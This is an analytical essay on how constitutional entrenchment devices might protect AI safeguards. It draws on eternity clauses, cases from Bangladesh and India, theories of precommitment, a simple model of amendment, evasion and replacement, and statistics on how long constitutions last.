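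That still leaves judges considerable room to choose, as Bangladesh shows. Its Supreme Court borrowed the Indian doctrine in 1989, and in 1996 its parliament added a caretaker system to the constitution, under which a non-party government runs the country during elections. *A Moderate Account of Constituent Power* (Mahtab, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court's highest bench, the Appellate Division, later found this system unconstitutional, then set aside that ruling and endorsed the system on 12 March 2026. Between those two decisions, the court's High Court Division held that the system was part of the basic structure. Within about fifteen years, judges applying the same doctrine had ruled both that parliament could not add the system and that it could not remove it.

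The democratic objection to striking down amendments is that a supermajority of elected representatives should be able to change the rules that govern them, even for the worse. Roznai agrees that the people may make such changes, but says their delegates may not. On this view, a court that voids an amendment protects the people's authority by returning the question to them, much as courts keep parliament and government within their separate powers.

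How convincing this is depends on whether voters have any way to respond to the court. In Kenya, amendments on matters listed in the constitution go to a referendum. Indian voters have no such procedure, so once their Supreme Court declares something part of the basic structure, the only ways to change it are to persuade later judges or to make a new constitution outside the law.

The theory also protects a constitution's basic structure whether or not that structure deserves it. Hungary left communism by amending its 1949 constitution until little of it remained, and Chile returned to democracy by amending a dictatorship's constitution. Under a literal reading of the theory, both changes exceeded the delegated power to amend. Roznai acknowledges these cases and points to their drawbacks, including doubts about the legitimacy of Hungary's new order and the survival of authoritarian elements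 in Chile. A peaceful transition through a flawed procedure still seems much better than waiting for a flawless one, even if a clean break might have avoided those problems.

### Can an amendment make itself unamendable?

Most countries are not about to write new constitutions, so anyone who wants an unamendable AI safeguard would probably have to add it by amendment. For AI safeguards, the most important question here is therefore whether a clause added by amendment could bind later amenders.

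Legislators have tried before to use an amendment to restrict later amendments. In 1884, France amended its 1875 constitution to ban abolishing the republican form of government. In 1861, the US Congress tried to keep the South in the Union by proposing the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it. Had it taken effect and bound later amenders, the Thirteenth Amendment could not lawfully have abolished slavery in 1865.

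Roznai denies that it would have bound them, because only the people, as makers of the constitution, can limit those who amend it. A clause added by amendment has the same authority as a later amendment, so the later one prevails. The German view that later additions to Articles 1 and 20 are not eternal rests on the same argument. *Amending the Unamendable* (2018) applies this reasoning to the right to resist anyone seeking to abolish the constitutional order. Parliament added this right to Article 20 in 1968 and could remove it, even though the article is protected.

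There are decent arguments on the other side. An amendment becomes part of the constitution, and most constitutions give it the same legal force as the original text. The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen saw no reason why a legal rule could not provide for its own permanence, though he thought it might still lose its validity if everyone stopped obeying it. If the power to amend includes the power to change the amendment rule, amenders should be able to tighten that rule as well as loosen it.

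The founders' claim to higher authority can also be weak. Roznai notes that foreign powers were involved in making the constitutions of Japan and Germany after 1945, and German voters never approved the Basic Law in a referendum. An AI safeguard that passed parliament by a supermajority and then won a national vote could have a better claim to represent the will of the people. Under Gözler's formal theory, constituent power can change a single provision without rewriting the whole constitution, so long as it acts outside the amendment procedure. A country could therefore, in principle, hold an extraordinary vote to give one AI clause founding status. It would be hard to get its courts to accept the vote as an act of constituent power rather than an irregular amendment.

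Courts in Bangladesh have considered this question. In 2011 the government of Sheikh Hasina passed the Fifteenth Amendment, which added an eternity clause, Article 7B. The clause made about a third of the constitution unamendable: the preamble, all the articles in the first three parts and any other provision relating to the basic structure. One protected article required public offices to display a portrait of Hasina's father, the country's first leader. Sarker reports in *From Fortress to Forums* that the legal scholar Lima Aktar identified a further danger. Parliament could still insert new articles into the protected parts, and the clause would then make them unamendable too.

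Protesters drove Hasina from power in August 2024. On 17 December, the High Court Division of the Supreme Court of Bangladesh voided Article 7B in *Dr. Badiul Alam Majumdar & ors Vs. Government of Bangladesh & ors* (2025). The judges reasoned that no generation or parliament can bind its successors. They noted that Article 7B applied "notwithstanding" the amendment rule in Article 142, while Article 142 applied notwithstanding everything else, and they gave priority to Article 142. They also held that Article 7B could not belong to the basic structure because it was not in the original constitution.

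The last argument is hard to reconcile with the judges' holding elsewhere in the judgment that the caretaker system had become part of the basic structure in 1996, even though it was also added by amendment. They explained that it reflected a consensus of the main parties and the public. If so, a provision's origin matters less than how widely people support it and how closely it is tied to something fundamental like free elections.

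The court did enforce one form of entrenchment that amenders had created. An earlier amendment had required a referendum before parliament could change certain provisions, and parliament dropped this requirement in 2011 without holding one. The High Court Division voided the repeal, and The Daily Ittefaq's *SC restores caretaker government, referendum provisions* (2026) reported that a four-member bench of the Appellate Division upheld the ruling on 9 July 2026. One case in one country proves little, especially as the new government's attorney general attacked much of the 2011 amendment instead of defending it. But a referendum requirement, unlike an absolute ban, leaves voters a lawful way to change their minds, which is a reason to treat the two differently.

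Most founding eternity clauses, like Germany's, do not explicitly forbid their own amendment. Some lawyers would therefore let amenders delete the ban first and change the protected rule afterwards, and others would allow both changes at once. Roznai rejects both as a fraud on the constitution and thinks courts should treat every such clause as protecting itself. In 1989 Portugal's politicians removed collective ownership of the means of production from the list of unamendable principles in the 1976 constitution, and nobody asked the constitutional court to review the change.

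### AI safeguards that a court could protect

A court could most easily protect an AI safeguard if the makers of a new constitution had placed it in an eternity clause, and the safeguard's subject would matter little. If the clause barred AI systems from launching nuclear weapons, judges could void an amendment that allowed such launches without deciding whether the ban was part of the nation's identity, though they would still have to decide what counts as launching.

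Without such a clause, only a few AI safeguards have a realistic chance of surviving an amendment, and only where courts accept implied limits on the amending power. Access to human judges has the best chance. The *Minerva Mills* court struck down an attempt to shut out judicial review, and the Supreme Court of Bangladesh voided a provision that let parliament give the High Court Division's powers to any other court. An amendment that sent claims about fundamental rights to an AI tribunal, with no appeal to a human court, would meet the same objection. An amendment that let an AI system make laws in place of an elected parliament probably would too. In Kenya, an opponent of either change would have to rely on the referendum requirement instead.

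Implied limits would not protect licensing and other technical rules, because a constitution without those rules is still recognizably the same constitution. Germany's guarantee of human dignity does not protect them either.

Writing such rules into a constitution by amendment could create a new problem. Roznai is suspicious of amendments that give constitutional status to what is really ordinary legislation, because the amenders may be trying to shield it from judicial review. A company facing a detailed licensing rule in the constitution could make that argument, though it would be unlikely to succeed in most courts. A short principle that barred parliament from changing or repealing it without a referendum would be safer than a permanent ban.

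## Theories of why binding rules hold, bend or break

When Colombia's Constitutional Court refused Álvaro Uribe a third term, he left office even though he was popular, had a majority in Congress and commanded the army. The text of the constitution cannot fully explain why he complied, since presidents elsewhere have ignored similar texts. Political theorists have long argued about whether a people should bind itself, but they have paid less attention to why powerful people accept being bound. Those designing an AI safeguard for a constitution need good answers to both questions, because a rule that deserves protection can still fail if no one is willing to respect it.

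### Ulysses and the mast

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster built a theory of precommitment on a story from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast, plug their own ears with wax and ignore him if he begs for release. In Elster's theory, people who can foresee that they will choose badly under temptation may do better to remove the choice while they are calm. He suggested that societies could use constitutions this way.

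The argument for binding rules is strongest when lawmakers can predict the temptation to break them and the damage would be permanent. A parliament might agree in peacetime that no AI system should have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. In a crisis, with generals warning that the enemy's automated systems react faster, the same parliament might hand over that authority within a day. If this led to a nuclear war, there might be no later parliament to correct the mistake.

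The American political theorist Stephen Holmes gave the argument a more democratic form in *Passions and Constraint* (1995). He argued that constitutional rules also give people power, even as they take some away. Grammar limits how we can combine words, but without it we could hardly say anything. Likewise, voters cannot decide anything until some rule settles who may vote and how to count the votes. Limits can also strengthen those who accept them. A king who cannot repudiate his debts finds it easier to borrow, an argument Holmes took from the sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin. By the same logic, patients might share their records with a public hospital's AI system more readily if the constitution reliably kept the police from seeing those records.

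Binding rules also help rivals strike bargains. The legal scholar Rosalind Dixon noted on the blog Balkinization (2022) that politicians have less reason to negotiate a constitutional compromise if the next majority can easily undo it.

Elster later withdrew much of the Ulysses analogy. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he conceded that constitution-makers often bind others, such as their rivals and later generations, and quoted a historian's remark that people in politics try to bind only others, never themselves. He also doubted that a society could bind itself at all, because it has nothing outside itself to serve as the mast. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011) traces this doubt to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that a sovereign bound only to himself can release himself whenever he pleases.

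People who write AI safeguards may well be binding others rather than themselves. A large AI company could support a constitutional licensing rule because it can afford the license and its smaller competitors cannot. The rule might still be good, but calling it self-restraint would be misleading.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

The classic case against binding the future is in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*. Jefferson wrote it as American minister in Paris, while the French were drafting their first constitution. He began from a principle he thought self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its produce without owning it outright. If people could pledge their land for debts lasting beyond their own lives, they could use up what belonged to their successors. Jefferson thought the same was true of a whole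 generation.

To calculate how long a generation's authority lasts, Thomas Jefferson used a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon, which recorded the ages at which 23,994 people had died. He imagined a society in which that many people were born every year and died at the ages in the table. It would always have 617,703 members, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He held that a decision loses its authority after that time, because a majority of the adults who could have agreed to it are dead.

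Jefferson applied the limit first to public debt. He imagined that earlier French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equaled the whole net produce of French land, and asked whether the living French would have to hand their country over to the lenders. He then extended the limit to every law and constitution, writing that enforcing one for longer than 19 years is "an act of force and not of right".

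The number depends on the mortality table. In a stable population where everyone lived to 81, half of the adults over 21 would be dead after 30 years, so Jefferson's method would now give a term of roughly that length. That would be a very long time in AI, since 30 years ago Garry Kasparov could still beat the best chess computer.

Jefferson argued that the living cannot rely on repeal to get rid of laws they dislike, because it is much harder than it looks. Representation is unequal, factions capture public bodies, and bribery and private interests get in the way. He therefore thought a law that expires is easier to control than one that somebody has to repeal. His objection is much stronger against an eternity clause. But the same obstacles would also make it harder to renew a good law. A company with enough influence to block a repeal could also block the renewal of an AI safeguard.

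James Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens. The law professor Ilan Wurman explains in the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* that Madison thought these improvements, including the constitution, created a debt that the living owe. Madison also argued that people tacitly consent to a law if they could repeal it but don't. This argument applies to ordinary laws, but not to unamendable ones. Dixon and Landau (2018) observe in *Tiered Constitutional Design* that when change is legally impossible, nobody can tell whether a rule survives because people support it.

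### Waldron on disagreement

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron attacked the Ulysses analogy in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knows in advance that his wish to steer toward the Sirens will be madness. But voters who want to change a constitutional right have usually thought about it calmly and rationally, and disagree with the founders, often on a question where reasonable people differ.

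Waldron imagined a woman called Bridget who settles on a belief in God after long uncertainty. She locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key, telling the friend never to return it. Later her doubts come back and she asks for the key. By refusing, the friend would be taking sides in Bridget's argument with herself, unlike someone who takes car keys from a drunk. Waldron thought judges who enforce an old right against a later majority are in the friend's position. Unlike a mechanical constraint, judges also have to interpret the right, and they settle their own disagreements by majority vote.

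Much of AI policy looks more like Bridget's problem than Ulysses's, because experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and which safeguards work, and few of them are acting on a passing temptation. A ban on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons resembles Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, while a licensing rule for training AI models is more like Bridget's locked library.

Dixon offers a partial answer in *Justification by constitution and tiered constitutional design?* (2024). She accepts that people can reasonably disagree about most constitutional norms, but thinks they have far less room to do so about the "democratic minimum core", the institutions without which competitive elections would end. She would strongly entrench only those institutions. This seems a good reply to Waldron about elections, but it doesn't answer his objection for most AI safeguards.

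### Why powerful people obey

Lawyers tend to say that governments follow constitutional rules because courts make them. Levinson objects that this doesn't explain why people with money and guns obey judges. Madison, who drafted the US Bill of Rights, feared that written rights would be "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. He expected that if a rebellion alarmed the public enough, no written prohibition would stop the government from suspending protections against unlawful detention.

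One reason people obey rules is to coordinate with each other. Drivers care much less about which side of the road they use than about everyone using the same one. Politicians care a great deal about who wins an election, but the losers may still accept the result if the alternative is civil war. A clear rule also helps citizens resist together. When a president stays in office past a fixed date, everyone can see the violation and knows that others see it too. A ban on AI systems casting votes in parliament would serve this purpose better than a vague clause requiring "human control" of AI, because citizens would disagree about whether the government had broken the vague clause.

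Fear of retaliation is another reason binding rules hold. A governing party may leave the courts alone because it expects to need them in opposition. Levinson compares this to a repeated prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each side gains from cheating in any single round but loses if cheating ends the cooperation. Cooperation can last if the players care enough about the future, agree on what counts as cheating and see no final round coming. It fails when one side expects never to lose power. AI could make that expectation more likely, because a government that can automate surveillance and policing has less to fear from its opponents. A safeguard against such uses would then be weakest when the government was most able to adopt them.

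Rules also last because people invest in them. Parties organize themselves around an electoral system, and advocacy groups hire lawyers who know how to win in court. The longer a rule stands, the more they would lose if it were changed. This happens whether or not the rule is legally hard to amend, and Levinson concludes that legal entrenchment is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a rule hard to reverse in practice.

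He tentatively suggests that procedures hold better than fixed outcomes, because people who disagree about what to do can still agree about how to decide. On this view, an independent agency with the power to stop an AI system's release might outlast a list of forbidden systems. But agencies and courts are vulnerable too. After losing the election of 1800, the Federalist Party filled new federal courts with its own judges. Jefferson's party repealed the act that created those courts and began impeaching Federalist judges.

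### Entrenchment without a constitution

Some ordinary statutes are harder to remove than constitutional provisions. The standard American example is Social Security, the public pension program, which Congress could legally abolish by an ordinary majority. Before the program existed, older Americans had little political power. According to *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs 2015), the program gave them benefits to defend and the resources to organize. President Franklin Roosevelt intended this, and said that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the program.

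Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment, as opposed to formal entrenchment, which works through legal procedures. Politicians can achieve it by strengthening their allies or weakening their opponents, by changing who belongs to the electorate, or by moving decisions to a body that favors them. In Wisconsin, for example, public-sector unions mostly helped Democrats, and in 2011 the state's Republicans sharply restricted those unions' bargaining rights but exempted the ones that had endorsed the Republican governor.

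Their hypothetical example about climate policy is easy to adapt to AI. A coalition that expects to lose power could try to put emissions limits in the constitution. It could also create tradable emissions permits, whose owners would then lobby to keep the system, or delegate broad powers to a sympathetic environmental agency. Similarly, a law that required independent testing of AI systems before release would create testing firms, insurers that relied on the results, and engineers whose careers depended on both, all of whom would lose something if the law were repealed. Executive Order 14110 probably did not last long enough for anyone to build much of a business around it.

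This strategy also has problems. Testing firms would have an interest in selling tests, even obsolete ones, and that interest is only loosely related to safety. AI companies are also a constituency, with far more money, and policies that help them grow entrench their interests instead. Jefferson's objection still applies too. Levinson and Sachs ask why courts and scholars condemn unrepealable statutes as undemocratic but tolerate policies designed to have the same effect, and they find no fully persuasive answer.

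### A small model of amendment, evasion and replacement

In this illustrative model, a hypothetical coalition would gain B from ending a rule. It can amend the constitution at a loss of A, evade the rule at a loss of E, or replace the constitution at a loss of R. Evasion includes reinterpreting the rule and not enforcing it. The losses include concessions to other parties, protests, retaliation and the risk of failure. The coalition takes the available route with the smallest loss, but only if that loss is less than B. Otherwise, the rule holds.

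| Situation | B | A | E | R | What the coalition does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment rule | 10 | 4 | 8 | 12 | Amends, for a net gain of 6 |
| Eternity clause, weak courts | 10 | Forbidden | 8 | 12 | Evades, for a net gain of 2 |
| Eternity clause, strong courts | 10 | Forbidden | 15 | 12 | Nothing: the rule holds |
| Eternity clause, strong courts, larger gain | 14 | Forbidden | 15 | 12 | Replaces the constitution, for a net gain of 2 |

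A rule's survival can be judged by whether its text remains, whether it still constrains conduct, and whether the constitution containing it remains in force. Amendment fails the first test, evasion fails the second while leaving the text in place, and replacement fails the third.

With weak courts, making amendment harder soon stops helping. Once A exceeds 8, the coalition evades the rule instead of amending it, so a supermajority requirement that set A at 9 would protect the rule exactly as well as an eternity clause. Drafters would do better to focus on whoever enforces the rule. Strong courts protect it, but they also make replacement the easiest way to escape the rule, and replacement becomes worthwhile once B exceeds 12.

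This is a particular worry for AI because B could grow quickly. A ban on autonomous weapons is easy to respect while such weapons work badly. If they became decisive in war, a government that had willingly obeyed the ban might be willing to abandon the constitution.

Functional entrenchment looks effective in the model because it can make it harder to amend a safeguard, evade it and replace the constitution, all at once. People who profit from the safeguard have reason to fight an amendment, sue over evasion and oppose a new constitution that leaves it out.

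The model treats the costs as independent, but they are not. Contiades and Fotiadou (2019), in *Constitutional Resilience and Unamendability*, compare the legal and political obstacles to change to communicating vessels, in which pressure that meets resistance in one place moves to another. Forbidding amendment could therefore lower E, because judges would come under pressure to provide the flexibility that parliament lacks. It could also lower R by giving the coalition a respectable argument for a new constitution. Dixon and Landau think leaders in many countries treat amendment and replacement as substitutes, although replacement is virtually unthinkable in the United States.

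The model leaves out other important things. Members of a coalition want different things and may misjudge A, E or R. Evasion often delivers only part of B, as when a government gets some of the surveillance it wanted. Some officials obey a constitution because they think it is right to, without calculating anything. R covers only the coalition's losses from replacement, but everyone else may lose their courts and rights. We also can't use the model to judge whether a rule deserves to last. Political scientists can estimate A by counting veto players, the actors who must agree to a change, but E and R are much harder to estimate in advance, and it is easy to pick numbers afterwards that fit what happened.

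### Tiered amendment

Dixon and Landau would make most of a constitution fairly easy to amend and reserve strict amendment rules for a small core. In the model, this tiering keeps amendment difficulty (A) low for provisions that often need revising, so nobody has to evade them or overthrow the constitution to change them. It raises A for the core without making amendment impossible.

Section 74 of South Africa's constitution requires a three-quarters vote in the National Assembly to amend the founding values and a two-thirds vote for any other amendment. It also gives the provinces a say through a second chamber. Under the text on acts.co.za's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996), six of the nine provinces must support any amendment to the founding values or the Bill of Rights. Other amendments need their support only if the change affects the provinces or their chamber,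 according to the copy in ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 4*. Whoever proposes an amendment must publish it at least 30 days before introducing it and may not bundle it with unrelated legislation. The three-quarters requirement also protects itself from amendment by a smaller majority, unlike the equivalent rule in New Zealand's electoral law.

A South African drafter could put a right to a human judge in the Bill of Rights and a duty to test AI models among the ordinary provisions. Few AI safeguards would belong in the top tier if it held only provisions essential to democracy, though a ban on AI counting votes without a human check might qualify.

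Tiering can fail because nobody knows in advance how hard an amendment threshold will be to meet. A two-thirds requirement forces negotiation when several strong parties compete, but very little when one party dominates, as the Congress Party did in India and the African National Congress did in South Africa. Drafters can also put too much in the top tier. Ecuador's constitution has an unusually long list of rights and requires a constituent assembly for any amendment that restricts them, which restores much of the rigidity that tiering is meant to avoid.

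Someone also has to decide which tier an amendment belongs to, and in Ecuador the Constitutional Court does this. When President Rafael Correa tried to abolish presidential term limits, his opponents argued that this changed the state's fundamental structure and therefore needed a referendum. In 2014 the court let him use the lowest tier, which required only a vote of the legislature he controlled. It reasoned partly that the change expanded voters' rights by giving them more candidates. In the model, this ruling by a friendly court cut A to almost nothing.

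Protests then forced Correa's side to delay the change until after the 2017 election. His successor, Lenín Moreno, wanted voters to restore term limits, but the court might well have called this a restriction of rights and demanded a constituent assembly. According to Dixon and Landau, Moreno used a questionable maneuver to call the referendum before the court could rule, and he won it easily in February 2018.

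Dixon and Landau see referendums as a useful extra hurdle. Voters in Venezuela in 2007 and Bolivia in 2016 rejected plans by popular presidents to stay in power longer. But Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, put a narrower proposal to voters two years later and won.

### Provisions that expire

The legal scholar Ozan Varol defines a temporary constitution as one that sets its own end date and lapses then unless the country re-enacts it through the regular amendment procedure (as reported in Albert 2013, *New Scholarship Review*). A single provision can also be given an end date, as Swiss voters have done with bans on certain technologies.

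An expiry date mainly reduces what a coalition gains by acting early. Suppose that ending an AI safeguard is worth 14 to a coalition, and that half of this gain would come after the safeguard expires. The coalition will get that half anyway if it waits, so ending the safeguard now adds only 7. That is less than the burden of evading the rule, which is 8 even when courts are weak. Expiry also answers much of Jefferson's complaint and gives legislators a deadline for learning whether the safeguard works.

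Supporters of a safeguard that expires unless renewed have to win again. If renewal requires two thirds, opponents need just over one third to block it. A company that could never find enough votes to repeal the safeguard might easily find enough to let it lapse. Drafters could allow renewal by a simple majority, though a hostile majority could then end the safeguard by doing nothing. Dixon and Landau describe an alternative proposed by Albert, in which a provision would be unamendable for a fixed period and then amendable only through a demanding procedure. An AI safeguard designed this way would stay in force until somebody gathered the votes to remove it.

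An expiry date can also just postpone a conflict. Congress banned the import of slaves starting on 1 January 1808, the first day the US constitution allowed such a ban.

### Fixed principles and detailed statutes

A constitution can state a principle and leave the detail to ordinary legislation. A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, distinguishes clauses that require legislation from clauses that only authorize it. Some American states adopted clauses requiring their legislatures to limit working hours. Others adopted clauses authorizing labor laws, to stop judges from striking them down.

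Mandatory and permissive clauses could both be useful for AI. A mandatory clause might require the law to provide for independent testing of AI systems capable of killing large numbers of people. A permissive clause might allow parliament to restrict the training of AI models, which would help if companies challenged the restrictions as violations of free speech or property rights. It would not stop a later parliament from repealing them.

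Leaving the detail to statute lowers B. Most of the irritation a safeguard causes probably comes from its thresholds and paperwork, and if parliament can change those by statute, fewer people will want to remove the principle. But it also lowers E, because parliament might never pass the required law, or might pass one with a test that every model passes. Courts can respond by setting a deadline, as Germany's did after the 2004 ruling on bugging homes, but judges are poorly equipped to write a testing standard.

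Contiades and Fotiadou note that detail can itself make a constitution rigid, because it leaves courts and politicians less room for interpretation. Nobody can plausibly read a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as 10²⁷. But as the number went out of date, more people would have a good reason to remove it. A sensible compromise would make the constitution precise about procedure and general about technology. For example, it could require an independent body to set the threshold in public every two years, without specifying the number.

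### Waiting for an election

Some constitutions delay amendments. In Greece, one parliament must propose an amendment and the parliament elected next must adopt it. The constitution also forbids a new round of amendments within five years of the last. Dixon and Landau favor such delays because leaders who want to extend their power often rely on temporary majorities, which may be gone by the second vote.

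The delay raises A most for a coalition that is in a hurry or expects to lose the election. It raises A much less for a coalition with lasting support, which is the attraction of the design. But a single amendment seldom decides an election. A government could win on the economy and then claim a mandate to repeal an AI safeguard that few voters had thought about. Delay also does not raise E, so an impatient government may evade the rule instead of amending it.

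Requiring an election before an amendment can pass also delays repairs. If a safeguard proved dangerously weak, Greece could need years to strengthen it, while AI systems continued to improve. Drafters could require the intervening election only for amendments that weaken a safeguard, but judges would then have to decide which amendments do that, and they could misclassify some. Ecuador's court, for example, described the abolition of term limits as an expansion of rights.

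Delay can also come after the vote. In *Make Me Democratic, But Not Yet*, Herz-Roiphe and Grewal (2015) examine "sunrise amendments", which take effect only after a long time. They argue that legislators behave more disinterestedly when a rule will not apply to them soon. If the repeal of an AI safeguard took effect ten years after the vote, a company hoping to sell a forbidden product next year would gain little by lobbying for repeal, so B would fall. But the delay would weaken accountability, because the legislators who voted for the repeal could have left politics long before it took effect.

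## Statistics on how long constitutions last

If governments replace constitutions that they cannot amend, rigid constitutions should have shorter lives than flexible ones. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tested this in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, using nearly every national constitution since 1789. The paper is the second draft of a study they later expanded into a book.

### What the study counted

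The data cover every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. A document counts as a constitution if it carries a name such as "Constitution" or "Basic Law", establishes itself as the highest law, or changes the basic pattern of authority by creating or suspending an executive or a legislature. About 90% qualify by name. Of the 792 constitutions in the data, countries had replaced 518 by 2006 and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force.

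Elkins and colleagues call a change to a constitution an amendment, however large, if the country follows the constitution's own amendment rule, and a replacement if it doesn't. The US constitution counts as a replacement for the Articles of Confederation because its framers ignored the amendment procedure in the Articles. South Korea, by contrast, overhauled its constitution by amendment for each of its six republics. *The Endurance of State Constitutions* (Friedman 2014) summarizes the later book as also counting revisions as replacements when the country labels the result a new constitution.

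### Eight years or nineteen?

Published figures for the typical lifespan of a constitution range from 8 to 19 years, mostly because they measure different things. The first draft of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2006) reported the plain lifespans of 736 constitutions, with a median of 8 years and a mean of 14.9. The mean is higher because a few constitutions are very old. As the data grew, the mean rose to 16 years for about 760 constitutions in the University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007) and to 17 in the second draft of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*.

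Raw lifespan figures make constitutions look more fragile than they are because they treat constitutions still in force as if they had just ended. A constitution adopted in 2000, for example, would have a recorded lifespan of six years in 2006. The first draft seems to have used such figures, since its mean of 39.4 years for North America is hard to explain unless it included the US constitution at its then-current age. Survival models avoid the problem by using only the fact that the constitution adopted in 2000 lasted *at least* six years. With this method, the second draft estimated that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and that 19% reach 50. The *Conclusion* of the finished book gives a predicted life expectancy of 19 years, the same number Jefferson proposed as a limit.

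The figure of nine years comes from the publisher's description of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009), which does not explain it. A research center at the University of Illinois posted the same description with "nineteen" in place of "nine". Nine is close to the plain median and nineteen is close to the survival estimate, so either could be correct, depending on the measure. Nineteen is the better estimate of how long a new constitution will probably last.

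These figures hide large regional differences. In a 2025 blog post, *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, the legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones calculated a mean lifespan of 43 years for 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada, but about 15 years for 289 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Jones also found that countries in these regions have replaced their constitutions less often since 1945. Elkins and colleagues found the opposite worldwide. Even after they adjusted for other factors, constitutions adopted after 1945 faced about 1.7 times the risk of ending that those adopted before 1919 did. The two findings are compatible because Jones left out Africa and Asia.

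### The risk in any one year

A hazard rate is the chance that a constitution ends in a given year if it has survived until then. If this chance is the same every year, at h, the share of constitutions that survive t years is (1 − h)^t. If half survive 19 years, then (1 − h)^19 = 0.5, and h is about 3.6%. At that rate, 69% would survive 10 years and 16% would survive 50.

The risk that a constitution will end changes with its age, but the pattern differs between versions of the study. The second draft found that about 7% of constitutions ended before they were two years old, and that the risk peaked around ages 10 and 35 and stayed fairly high until almost age 50. The book found a single peak, with the risk rising to about 27 in 1,000 at age 15 and then falling to about 20 in 1,000 at age 50, according to an extract in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009). The risk of divorce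 among Norwegian couples follows a roughly similar curve, peaking after six years.

The book estimates that half of constitutions reach age 19, but its yearly rates are too low to fit that estimate. Even if the risk were 27 in 1,000 every year, 59% would reach that age. The curve is therefore better evidence of how risk changes with age than of how high the risk is.

An AI safeguard added to a constitution that has already lasted 70 years should be more likely to last than one in a new constitution. Fragile constitutions tend to end early, so the old ones are mostly those that were sturdy from the start, and age itself may not strengthen a constitution.

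### Estimated effects

Elkins and colleagues assume that the main threat to a constitution is an executive who wants to exceed its limits. Such a leader can back down, have the constitution amended or reinterpreted, or discard it. Crises make discarding it more likely. Elkins and colleagues expected constitutions to be discarded less often if they were flexible (easy to adapt) and inclusive (made with wide public participation), and more often if they were specific (broad in coverage and detailed).

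Their main model uses 12,454 observations, each covering one country in one year, and includes 571 replacements. It is a Weibull model, which starts with a baseline risk that can rise or fall steadily with age and multiplies it by a factor, called a hazard ratio, for each characteristic of the country and its constitution. A ratio of 2 doubles the risk in any year, and 0.5 halves it. The table shows estimates from the second draft, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from its standard errors.

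| Factor | Hazard ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 2.21 | 1.7 to 2.8 |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Each recent new constitution in a neighboring country | 1.12 | 1.06 to 1.18 |
| Ease of amendment, from hardest to easiest | 0.05 | Not meaningful |
| Power of courts to review laws | 0.57 | 0.43 to 0.75 |
| Length of text, from shortest to longest | 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.75 |
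| Public ratification, where democracy scores zero | 1.41 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Change in that ratio for each added point of democracy | 0.91 | 0.82 to 1.01 |

Coups and military defeats make a constitution more likely to end. An index of internal conflict has an even larger hazard ratio, 45, but the estimate ranges from about 6 to more than 350, so it shows little more than that internal conflict raises the risk. Still, more than half of the constitutions that faced crises survived them.

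Constitutions that are easier to amend last much longer. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder. If the risk were constant over time, 0.7% of the easier constitutions and 4% of the harder ones would end each year.

The draft's standard error for flexibility rounds to zero, but the true uncertainty is greater. The draft first estimates how each amendment procedure affects the chance of an amendment, then uses those estimates as if they were exact measurements. It acknowledges that the standard errors need adjusting for this and that the adjustment is difficult. It also fills in missing data with yearly averages, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

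More specific constitutions, as measured by length, lasted longer, contrary to the common belief that the US constitution has survived because it is short and general. Friedman relays three explanations from the book. Bargaining over details brings out hidden disagreements early, the parties are reluctant to abandon a bargain that took so much work, and a detailed text gives them a reason to keep it up to date. But because the measure is the length of the whole document, drafters can't use it to determine whether a particular detail, such as a computing threshold for AI models, would help or hurt.

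The evidence on inclusion is weaker. Ratification by a referendum or an elected convention seems to make constitutions last longer in democracies but not in dictatorships, where referendums are often for show. Constitutions written while a country was becoming more democratic lasted slightly longer. Foreign occupation during drafting made no clear difference.

The results also changed between drafts. In the 2006 version, judicial review roughly tripled the risk, and the authors suspected this was because it had become common in a period when constitutions were short-lived. In the 2007 version, which adjusted for the time period, judicial review cut the risk by more than 40%. Length and public ratification had no clear effect in 2006. Of these design features, only flexibility lowered the risk in both versions.

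The book's estimates may also be more modest. In the chapter *An Epidemiological Analysis of Constitutional Mortality*, Elkins and colleagues write that design has almost as dramatic an effect as motorcycle helmets, which reduce deaths by 39%. Cutting a yearly risk of 3.6% by 39% would raise the share of constitutions reaching age 50 from 16% to about 33%. That increase is large, but much smaller than the gap between 13% and 70%.

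### Can a constitution be too flexible?

The 2006 draft predicted that very flexible constitutions would also end early, because rules that anyone can change give politicians little reason to rely on them. To test this, it included both the amendment rate and its square, which allows the risk of ending to fall at first and then rise as amendments become more frequent. The estimate for the squared term had the expected sign but was about as large as its standard error, so the test found no clear evidence that too much flexibility raises the risk. The book still recommends a balance between flexibility and rigidity, according to Friedman, but the case for it rests more on the purpose of a constitution than on these data.

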